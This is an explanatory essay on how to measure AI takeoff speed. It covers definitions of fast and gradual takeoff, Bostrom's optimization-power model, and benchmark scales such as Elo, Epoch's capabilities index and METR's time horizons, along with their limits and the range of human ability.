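# Measuring AI takeoff speed from the human–machine cognitive gap, compute, algorithms and economic output

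## What takeoff speed is and what could reveal it

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Takeoff speed is the time AI takes to get from one specified level to another, measured by either its abilities or its effects on the world. AI timelines, by contrast, concern when advanced AI arrives. Guesses about takeoff speed range from minutes to centuries, and the answer matters mainly because it determines how long people have to react. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, lists some consequences of a faster takeoff: less time for clear warnings of danger to appear, less time for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and a higher chance that one company or state gets decisively ahead of the rest.

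Nobody can measure takeoff speed directly, so forecasters have to reason from things they can measure, such as test scores, computing power and economic output. For those measurements to be useful, forecasters first have to be clear about what they are asking.

### Jump, duration, acceleration

People who argue over "slow" and "fast" takeoff often mean different things by those terms. In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Barnett (2020) collected the definitions in use after finding that people, when pressed for specifics, meant something quite different from what he had assumed. Much of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one.

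Takeoff speed involves three questions. The first is whether some system lands past human level when earlier progress gave no reason to expect it. This is called an abrupt crossing, or a discontinuity. In a gradual crossing, many intermediate systems come in between. The second question is how long the crossing takes in calendar time. The third is whether progress is accelerating, meaning that the growth rate is itself rising.

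A hypothetical case shows that progress without jumps can be either fast or slow. Suppose a weak human performer scores 1 on some ability and the best human scores 100, so that the human range (the span from the weakest performer to the best) covers a factor of a hundred. A machine starts at 1 and improves by about 2.3% every day, which doubles its score every month. Its growth rate never changes, so anyone could predict its course by extending a straight line on a logarithmic plot, yet it passes the best human in less than seven months. If its score doubled every three years instead, the curve would have the same shape, but the machine would take about twenty years to pass the best human.

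A jump doesn't guarantee a short passage either. A machine might stay at 1 for a decade, jump to 10 overnight because of a new technique, and then take forty years to get from 10 to 100.

For acceleration, suppose the first doubling takes twelve months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The total time, 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on, approaches 24 months but never exceeds it. Seven doublings, enough to cover the whole range, take just under two years, compared with seven years if the machine doubled once a year. After the first year, the accelerating machine has doubled once, like the steady one, so a forecaster would find them hard to tell apart. This kind of growth is called hyperbolic because it would reach infinity at a finite date, though a real process would hit some limit first.

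Davidson makes the same point about real AI in the summary of his report, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, where he says that even without a sudden kink, the slope could be steep enough for takeoff to last under a year. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, also separates speed from continuity, and treats continuity as a measure of surprise. But it ties fast takeoff to faster-than-exponential growth, although exponential growth can also be fast enough, as in the monthly doubling above.

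Whether something counts as a jump also depends on how often people measure it. Testers who checked the monthly-doubling machine once a year would record a 4,096-fold jump. *Modelling Continuous Progress*, an essay on takeoff models, gives a historical example. World output over the last 10,000 years fits a single hyperbolic curve, but the industrial revolution seems sudden on a scale of millennia.

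The word "slow" adds to the confusion, because many writers use it to mean "smooth". *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff may well be quicker in calendar time. When AI improves smoothly, middling systems help to build better ones, and that help comes earlier than it would if AI improved in a late leap. It is safer to describe the smoothness of a takeoff as "gradual" or "abrupt" and to give its duration in months or years.

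### From Good to Bostrom

The idea that machines might rapidly surpass people goes back at least to Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. I. J. Good, a statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". His argument doesn't establish whether the explosion would take an afternoon or a century.

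Nearly fifty years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to identify what the rate would depend on. He first separated Good's thesis from a general economic speed-up. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, had modelled an economy in which software copies of human brains do the work. Its output doubled every few months, although no mind in the model was smarter than a person. Good's thesis instead depends on what Yudkowsky called returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking ability an AI gains by using its present ability to improve itself. If each round of improvement leads to a smaller one, the process fizzles out.

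The philosopher Nick Bostrom put durations on the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. For him takeoff starts when a machine reaches human level and ends when it is radically superintelligent. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, sets out his three classes. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a moderate or fast takeoff likelier than a slow one, and he organised his reasons around a single relation:

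rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system smarter, whoever supplies it. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. If both double, the system keeps improving at the same pace.

Suppose the system does the work of improving itself, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of change of intelligence is proportional to *I*, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, the two cancel and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance falls as *I* rises, growth is faster than exponential, and it is hyperbolic if recalcitrance is proportional to 1/*I*. Self-improvement alone therefore doesn't determine how intelligence grows, which also depends on how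 quickly further improvements get harder to find.

Bostrom's "crossover" is the point at which a system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement. The reading-group guide gives an example far from that point. Suppose Google makes finding things on the internet 10% faster, and its staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching the internet. The company then saves 0.05% of its time and makes the next improvement 1.0005 times as fast, so the feedback is negligible. The feedback is now much stronger at AI companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026. Code is only one part of research, so this figure does not show that Anthropic has passed the crossover.

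The guide questions Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff. Bostrom expected low recalcitrance partly because a new human-level machine could read the whole internet and quickly learn a great deal. The guide objects that the machine would probably have read most of it already on its way to human level. This objection has held up, since developers trained language models on huge amounts of internet text long before those models could match people at most work. A deeper difficulty is that neither intelligence nor recalcitrance has an agreed unit. Bostrom's relation helps in sorting arguments, but to estimate how many months a takeoff would last, a forecaster has to replace each term with something measurable.

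### Two kinds of takeoff, two lines

Davidson distinguishes capability takeoff, how quickly AI's abilities improve as they approach and pass those of humans, from impact takeoff, how quickly AI's effects on the world grow. A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can be faster than the other. Regulation and safety concerns might keep very capable systems out of the economy and ease only over decades, so the effects would grow slowly even if abilities improved quickly. Or the delay between building a system and using it might shrink as systems improve, so the effects would arrive closer together than the abilities did.

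In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) divide AI's development and effects into three stages: a capability exists somewhere, usually inside the company that developed it; it enters widely used products; and it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or security. History gives little guidance on how much time will pass between stages. Productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. As the RAND study points out, a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

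A takeoff speed is meaningful only once its start and end points are defined. Two people could agree on the entire future course of AI progress and still quote different speeds because they measure different parts of it. Bostrom measures from human level to radical superintelligence. Davidson measures an earlier period, from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, and stops where Bostrom starts. On Open Philanthropy's page for his report, Davidson says he thinks the larger disagreement is about the period before human level, when AI is already hugely consequential.

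The choice of finish line can greatly change a forecast, as a 2023 survey of AI researchers discussed by Sarma and colleagues shows. Respondents gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same thing. Some of that 69-year gap may reflect a real belief that adoption is slow, and some of it is surely an effect of wording. A forecaster who picks a finish line casually can be off by more than the entire length of the takeoff.

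### What can stand in for the thing itself

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of one that nobody can measure directly. Some proxies for AI progress are inputs to development: money, researchers, better algorithms, and training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Others are outputs, and the most common output measure is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models with each other and sometimes with people.

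Inputs are easier to count, and their physical units remain usable as models improve. But Sarma and colleagues call input thresholds crude, since the same amount of computing can produce models of different ability, developers can deliberately stay just under a threshold, and companies keep many of the figures secret. Benchmarks are closer to what people care about, but the leading ones often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score near the top and the test can no longer tell them apart. A flat line on an old benchmark therefore usually reflects the limits of the test.

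An indicator's timing also matters. A leading indicator moves before the thing of interest does, and a lagging indicator moves after it. Economic output is a lagging indicator. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains why by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and a part that isn't. As an invented example, suppose the AI part begins at 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows at 3%. In the fourth year the whole economy grows by 3.7%, which few people would notice. In the eighth year it grows by 12%, and in the eleventh by 45%. The AI part grows at the same rate throughout, but at first it is too small to have much effect on total growth. Davidson adds that the economic signs may appear only long after AI has acquired dangerous abilities.

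The best candidate for a leading indicator is how much AI speeds up AI research, because that is where Good's loop would first close. A story in Yudkowsky's paper shows why the loop should be measured separately. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago tested a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. The key number was *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. As the team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod in six-inch steps, the neutron count rose each time and then levelled off. Fermi knew from his calculations that the next pull would be different, which someone extrapolating from the earlier counts would not have expected. With another twelve inches out, *k* reached 1.0006, and the count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down.

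The pile also shows that the length of each cycle matters as much as the return from it. The count climbed as slowly as it did only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Had the immediate neutrons alone given the same *k*, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. This is one reason Chan and colleagues concentrate on software. Developers can use a better AI system for research almost at once, but must wait years for factories to produce better hardware. The researchers want companies to report the share of research contributions that AI produces and how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving, since much of the evidence is visible only inside the companies. Yudkowsky rightly disclaims any argument by analogy here. Fermi had a working theory of neutrons, but there is no comparable theory of how hard it is to improve a mind, so measurements of the AI research loop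 will be much rougher than his.

### Putting growth rates in the same units

Different authors report growth in different units. Some give a yearly multiple, some a doubling time, and some orders of magnitude, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten. These all describe the same thing. If a quantity grows by a factor *g* each year, then

orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀ *g*

doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log *g*

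A quantity that grows fivefold each year gains about 0.7 orders of magnitude, because the base-ten logarithm of 5 is 0.699. The base-ten logarithm of 2 is 0.301, so the quantity doubles every 12 × 0.301 ÷ 0.699 = 5.2 months.

| Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.03 times (3%) | 0.013 | 23 years |
| 2 times | 0.30 | 12 months |
| 3 times | 0.48 | 7.6 months |
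| 5 times | 0.70 | 5.2 months |
| 10 times | 1.00 | 3.6 months |

Conversely, a doubling time of *d* months corresponds to a yearly multiple of 2 to the power 12/*d*. This conversion is useful when a doubling time changes, because the change tends to look smaller than it is. A fall in doubling time from seven months to four raises yearly growth from 3.3 times to 8 times.

Orders of magnitude are convenient because growth factors can be combined by adding them instead of multiplying. Suppose training compute grows 5 times a year, while better algorithms make each operation 3 times as effective. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 15 times a year, which is 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 orders of magnitude. But a model with ten times the effective compute is not ten times as clever in any sense that anyone has defined, and measuring how much its abilities improve takes separate evidence.

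### The order of the job

The forecaster first chooses a scale on which both machines and people can be scored, since the start and end of takeoff can't be defined without one. The next step is to measure the gap on that scale between the best machines and human performers of various strengths. The forecaster then checks the record for jumps and for acceleration, which need different tests. A trend continues only as long as whatever drives it, so the forecaster next examines the inputs, starting with computing power and then moving to algorithms and data. After that, the forecaster measures how much AI is already speeding up its own development, because a strong enough feedback loop would break any extrapolation from the inputs. The forecaster can then calculate a takeoff speed from these measurements and check it against the economy. Economic output lags, but a benchmark can mislead in ways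 that world output can't. If output still hasn't moved years after an apparent takeoff, either the obstacles to using AI are severe or the scale was measuring the wrong thing.

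## Choosing a scale for comparing machines with humans

A scale for measuring takeoff must rate both people and machines, and it must extend from near human level, where the machines start, to far beyond it, where they end. Forecasters mostly use raw benchmark scores, Elo ratings, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon, and an increase means something different on each.

### Raw scores and Elo ratings

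A raw benchmark score is the share of questions a model answers correctly. People can take the same test, so comparing them with machines is easy, but the comparison is informative only within a narrow range of ability. Guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question, so a score just above that is little evidence of ability. At the top, mistakes in the test limit scores to below 100%. MMLU, for example, has about 16,000 questions on academic and professional subjects. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of them contain errors, and since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. Those models improved a great deal in that time, but little of the improvement shows in their MMLU scores.

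Elo ratings, which come from chess, replace the fixed test with an opponent. If players A and B have ratings *R*_A and *R*_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

In the Elo system, two players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises the stronger player's chance to 64%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%, or odds of ten to one. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, wherever the two players are on the scale. An Elo step therefore has an exact meaning, which a percentage point on MMLU doesn't. In chess, people and machines can share one scale because they can play each other.

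A gap in Elo ratings measures only how often one player is expected to beat another. A player who wins 999 games in 1,000 is 1,200 points ahead, whether because they play brilliantly or because their opponent makes one bad mistake per game. Most work has no opponent, so someone has to judge which result is better. The website LMArena asks visitors to choose between two models' answers and turns the votes into ratings. Its ratings therefore measure what visitors like. The zero point of the scale is also arbitrary, so a player rated 2,000 isn't twice as good as one rated 1,000.

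### How the ECI joins many tests into one

Item response theory, the statistical method behind many human exams, treats a question much as Elo treats an opponent. The chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to whole benchmarks, and the research organisation Epoch AI uses their method for the ECI. Their formula is

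score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b × (*C*_m − *D*_b))

Here *m* is a model, *b* is a benchmark, and the score is the predicted fraction of the benchmark that the model gets right. *C*_m is the model's capability and *D*_b is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. The slope α_b describes how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

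To convert a score *p* back to capability, a forecaster inverts the curve to get *x* = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). Suppose two models score 88% and 27% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The first is ln(0.88 ÷ 0.12) = 2.0 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and the second is one unit below it, since ln(0.27 ÷ 0.73) = −1.0. The two models are therefore about three units apart. With a slope of 2, the same scores would put them only 1.5 units apart, because a steeper benchmark produces larger score differences between models of similar ability.

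The same two models look very different on easier and harder tests, even when every test has a slope of 1:

| Benchmark difficulty | Stronger model (capability 2) | Weaker model (capability −1) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 4.5 |
| 0 | 88% | 27% | 61 |
| 3 | 27% | 2% | 25 |

The capability gap is three units in every row. This consistency is its advantage over raw scores, provided that researchers can estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes.

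Ho and colleagues estimated the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their program starts every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. It can compare two models that share no benchmark, as long as other models and benchmarks connect them. The researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because these would provide too few connections.

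The benchmark scores don't determine where the scale's zero is or how big its unit is. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. Doubling them all and halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. So Ho and colleagues picked one benchmark, a common-sense reasoning test called WinoGrande, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. The public index uses a stretched scale, with fixed points of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Percentage comparisons aren't meaningful on these scales because the zero is arbitrary. GPT-5 is 66% above GPT-4 in the WinoGrande units, but only 1% above it if 100 is added to every figure.

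A single score can't fully describe a model. In the ECI data, Claude models did better than their capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that companies tune their models to the benchmarks they report. Models came out 0.12 units higher on those benchmarks than on others, but random splits of the benchmarks produced a gap that big about one time in five.

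Using each benchmark's average score creates a less obvious weakness. Ordinary item response theory uses answers to individual questions, but these are often unavailable for AI models. With averages, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the index without adding any information.

### Measuring ability in human working time

No one can tell from an ECI of 150 what a model can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, built a scale measured in hours of human work. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure.

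METR began by timing people. The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six were single steps that take seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Most of the others took between a minute and 30 hours, and seven were machine-learning research problems with a fixed rating of eight hours. METR used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On the longer tasks, the people were professionals who averaged about five years' experience and worked in the same environment as the AI agents.

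METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. The geometric mean suits these data because people's times on a task tend to differ by multiples. METR had no usable timings for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated their lengths.

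METR then tested agents, which are models combined with software that lets them run commands and see the results. Each agent tried each task about eight times, but METR now uses six runs. Each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets the pass mark to represent human performance.

The third step fits a logistic curve for each agent:

P(success) = σ(β × (ln *h* − ln *t*))

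Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Both *h* and β are estimated by the fit. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero, so the predicted success rate is σ(0), or 50%.

The logistic function reaches 0.8 when its input is ln 4, so the 80% horizon is *h* ÷ 4^(1/β), where *h* is the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86 has an 80% horizon of 120 ÷ 5 = 24 minutes, which means it fails about one in five tasks that take a person 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would distort the result.

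METR's formula is nearly the same as the ECI's, except that it measures difficulty by the logarithm of the time humans take, while the ECI estimates it from how AI models perform. Adding a new model therefore can't change an old model's horizon, and the horizon is measured in hours.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a horizon reflects how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can keep working. Agents usually finish the same tasks several times faster. A 50% success rate at the horizon also doesn't mean an agent has even odds on every task of that length. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

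The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues counted how many of 16 "messy" features, such as a changing environment or a limited resource, each of the longer tasks had. After accounting for task length, each additional feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. The average task had 3.2 of these features, while writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

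### Whose hours?

The human side of the scale is less certain than the formula makes it look, because the time a task takes depends on how well the person knows the code. When METR gave outside contractors some real problems from its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix took a staff member 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better, so a two-hour horizon means two hours for a capable person who is new to the code.

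Scoring the human testers as if they were AI agents gives them a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low because the pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to another task. That seems right, but it means that a model with a horizon above 1.5 hours hasn't necessarily overtaken the testers used to set the scale.

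In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the human timings are too poor to support any conclusion. METR had around three successful attempts per task, recruited people mainly through its staff's professional contacts, and paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness. It also paid bonuses for speed, but Witkin doubts that they were enough. Slow work would make the models look more capable than they are, but METR also discards failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are and so understates what the models can do.

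The usual defence is that a constant error shifts every horizon by the same factor and leaves the trend unchanged. Witkin replies that the error may not be constant, because real experts might do the long tasks much faster but the short ones only slightly faster, which would flatten the curve. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested part of this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the calculation. The horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. This is good evidence against the claim that the graph is worthless, but it doesn't fully answer Witkin. ErnestScribbler had no data to test whether stronger people had worked on the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time.

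The suite also has too few long tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228, in a version called Time Horizon 1.1, and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But since May 2026 METR has warned on its page that the suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and that METR could put the horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview only at 16 hours or more, with 95% confidence limits of 8.5 and 55 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points out that the human times for many of the longest tasks are also guesses.

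METR published newer measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, and open-ended tasks that require judgment. In one open-ended task, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. For the strongest models of late 2026, a forecaster should use this update and treat any older figure above 16 hours as "at least 16". But longer tasks make the scale depend more on estimated human times, and the work is harder to score automatically.

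### Why "accelerating" can depend on the axis

Saying that AI progress is accelerating means that ability rose more this year than last. That comparison needs an interval scale, on which equal steps represent equal amounts anywhere on the scale. Celsius is an interval scale because the rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the rise from 20 to 30. Finishing places in a race show only the order, not how far apart the runners were. The objection to every scale of AI ability is that the measurements give only an order, and the scale's builders chose the spacing.

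The logistic curve determines the spacing of capabilities on the ECI scale. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that levels off at 0% and 100%. The two versions fitted the data about equally well, but they can give different distances. On a benchmark of slope 1, the logistic curve makes the step from 50% to 88% worth 2.0 units and the step from 88% to 98% worth 1.9. The straight line makes the first step almost four times as large as the second. Using many overlapping benchmarks doesn't show which curve is right, but it reduces the difference, because most models score near the middle on some of them, where the two curves are close.

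Hours are an interval scale with a true zero, but they measure how long tasks take humans, and ability may not rise in proportion to that time. Kwa and colleagues put the time horizon of OpenAI's o1 at 39 minutes and o3's at 110. If ability were proportional to these times, the step from o1 to o3 would be almost twice as large as all the progress from the first computers to o1, which hardly anybody believes.

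A single series can look steady, explosive or nearly finished. Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion between their scale and METR's:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

Suppose capability rises by exactly 0.5 units a year, and each year's model takes a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3.

| Year | Capability | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.6 minutes | 18% |
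| 1 | 2.0 | 16 minutes | 50% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.7 hours | 82% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 11 hours | 95% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 69 hours | 99% |

All three columns describe the same machines. Capability rises in a straight line. The time horizon grows exponentially, by a factor of 6.3 a year, and increases by 58 hours in the last year. The benchmark score barely moves in that year, so a newspaper might report that AI progress had stalled. Plotting the time horizon on a logarithmic axis, as METR often does, turns the exponential into a straight line.

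Equal steps on a logarithmic scale of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through that easier range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so some of the trend's apparent acceleration around then could come from the choice of scale.

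The choice of tests can also distort the scale. People design new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, and many recent ones test mathematics, coding and step-by-step reasoning. Companies train models heavily on these same skills because a program can check the answers. As such tests accumulate, the index gives more weight to what the newest models do best, so their scores rise faster than they would on a broader set of tests. METR's tasks are skewed in the same way, so an upward bend in both records is weaker evidence than it would be if the two measurements were unrelated.

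### What the objection leaves standing

The objection is largely right about acceleration, but it matters less for takeoff speed. Stretching an axis never changes which of two systems is ahead. In the table above, the machine that reaches a capability of 3.0 also reaches 11 hours and 95%, all in year 3. Stretching also doesn't change the date when a machine first outscores a given group of people, or the time between passing one group and passing another. We can therefore measure takeoff speed from the order and the dates alone, without a scale that has equal steps. A different mix of tests can reverse the order of two models with different strengths, but that is a much smaller problem.

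Forecasters can also test a scale by predicting with it. In its 2026 study, Epoch AI took four records of AI progress and fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each. It scored the predictions against later models, added one more observation to the early part, and repeated this. Its main test covered the six months after each cut-off. A curve that keeps predicting well is useful for forecasting, whatever its units mean. But it predicts only more scores of the same kind, so its success can't show that equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of ability.

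A stronger check is to predict one scale from another. Ho and colleagues fitted their conversion formula on about 60% of the models that METR had tested and checked it on the rest. ECI-type capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Both scales are biased towards checkable technical work, but they do appear to measure something in common.

The remaining reply is to tie the scale to something people already understand. Ho and colleagues suggest using the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a unit, though they admit that nobody could say which tasks a model two such steps better could do. Human performers make better anchors for takeoff. A forecaster can mark where a novice, a typical professional and the best expert fall on a scale, then use those marks as start and end points. The distances between the marks may still be unequal, but each mark corresponds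 to a recognisable level of human performance. Working time is also useful because employers buy labour by the hour, as long as the forecaster specifies which workers' hours are being counted.

### Which scale for which question

The best way to tell whether machines have passed people at a particular job is usually the simplest, which is to compare their raw scores on the same test, provided neither scores near the minimum or maximum. Where machines and people can compete directly, as in chess, Elo ratings serve the same purpose over a much wider range of ability.

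The ECI is well suited to comparing models released several years apart, which have few tests in common. It gives the most continuous record of which models were ahead and when. It can also include people if they take enough of the same benchmarks.

The time horizon is the natural scale for estimating how much work an AI system could take over, and the 80% figure is more relevant than the 50% one when mistakes have serious consequences. It applies to well-defined technical tasks, measured by how long they take newcomers. Extending it to law or nursing would require new tasks and new human timings.

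No single scale can settle whether AI progress is accelerating. A forecaster should check whether the same bend appears in results from different kinds of task, and whether it remains when each set of results is replotted on a different scale. If the bend disappears when time horizons are plotted in logarithms of minutes instead of minutes, the forecaster can still predict when a model will reach a given horizon, but has no grounds for saying that AI ability itself is improving faster.

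## How wide the human range is and how long machines take to cross it

A scale that marks novices, professionals and top experts is useful to a forecaster only if they also know how long machines take to get from one mark to the next. Researchers debated this, mostly with arguments about brains and evolution, long before they could measure it.

### The village idiot, Einstein and the chimpanzee

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for a narrow range in *My Childhood Role Model*. He wrote that our scale of intelligence runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein because in everyday life we deal only with other people. He drew a longer scale, with a mouse and a chimpanzee near the left end, the village idiot and Einstein close together just after them, and a long stretch of line to their right. He argued that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum,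 so their brains differ by "engine tweaks" at most, while a chimpanzee's brain differs from theirs much more in design. When Yudkowsky showed the drawing at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

The drawing has no time axis, so inferring a takeoff speed from it requires assuming that the distance between two brain designs roughly matches the engineering work needed to get from one to the other. On that assumption, developers who have built a machine as clever as the village idiot have done almost all the work needed to build one as clever as Einstein. This claim about effort is compatible with Einstein being enormously better at physics, because brains with similar designs can differ greatly in what they achieve.

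The same reasoning has been applied to the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Human brains are only three or four times as big as chimpanzee brains, with few known differences in how they work, and the gap emerged quickly by evolutionary standards. Yet only humans have developed science and built cities. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of a debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, gives the usual inference that intelligence may have some "secret sauce", and that whoever finds it can advance very quickly.

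Yudkowsky's drawing depends on a large gap between chimpanzee and human brains, but the chimpanzee argument depends on a small one. Both can be true if the step from chimpanzee to human was small compared with everything evolution had done before, and the differences between humans are smaller still.

Even taken at face value, the chimpanzee argument needn't imply that takeoff would last only days. Suppose a chimpanzee-like AI model had to become three times as large to be human-like. Developers usually increase training data in proportion to model size, so training compute would rise about ninefold. If training compute grew fivefold a year, that would take log 9 ÷ log 5, or about 1.4 years. The transition could be much faster only if the model lacked an idea that developers could add to an existing system.

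Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits Christiano's reply about what evolution was selecting for into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had favoured cultural ability all along. The skills a chimpanzee needs to succeed overlap only a little with those needed for science or technology, so evolution may have passed over simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at both. The second is that AI developers will find such changes early because, unlike evolution, they are always trying to make their systems more useful, including the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee, which is already a product people pay for.

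The first claim is the weaker of the two. Learning from others looks useful to almost any social animal, so if a simple change would have made chimpanzees much better at it, it is odd that no other species acquired that change. Perhaps cultural learning is worthwhile only for an animal that is already clever in other ways. In that case usefulness rises steeply just below human level, and AI developers could see the same steep rise. Nobody has settled this for animals, but people can test Christiano's view in machines. If it is right, AI well short of the best humans should already be worth a lot.

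### How much people differ

People differ enormously in what they can do, which is the obvious objection to the idea that the human range is narrow. *The range of human intelligence*, from AI Impacts, a forecasting project led by Katja Grace, collects the evidence. On most tasks, people range from no ability to world champion, with some at every level between. The gaps are wide even within a single field. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100.

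Similar anatomy doesn't guarantee similar performance. Runners' bodies, like people's brains, all have nearly the same design, yet the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

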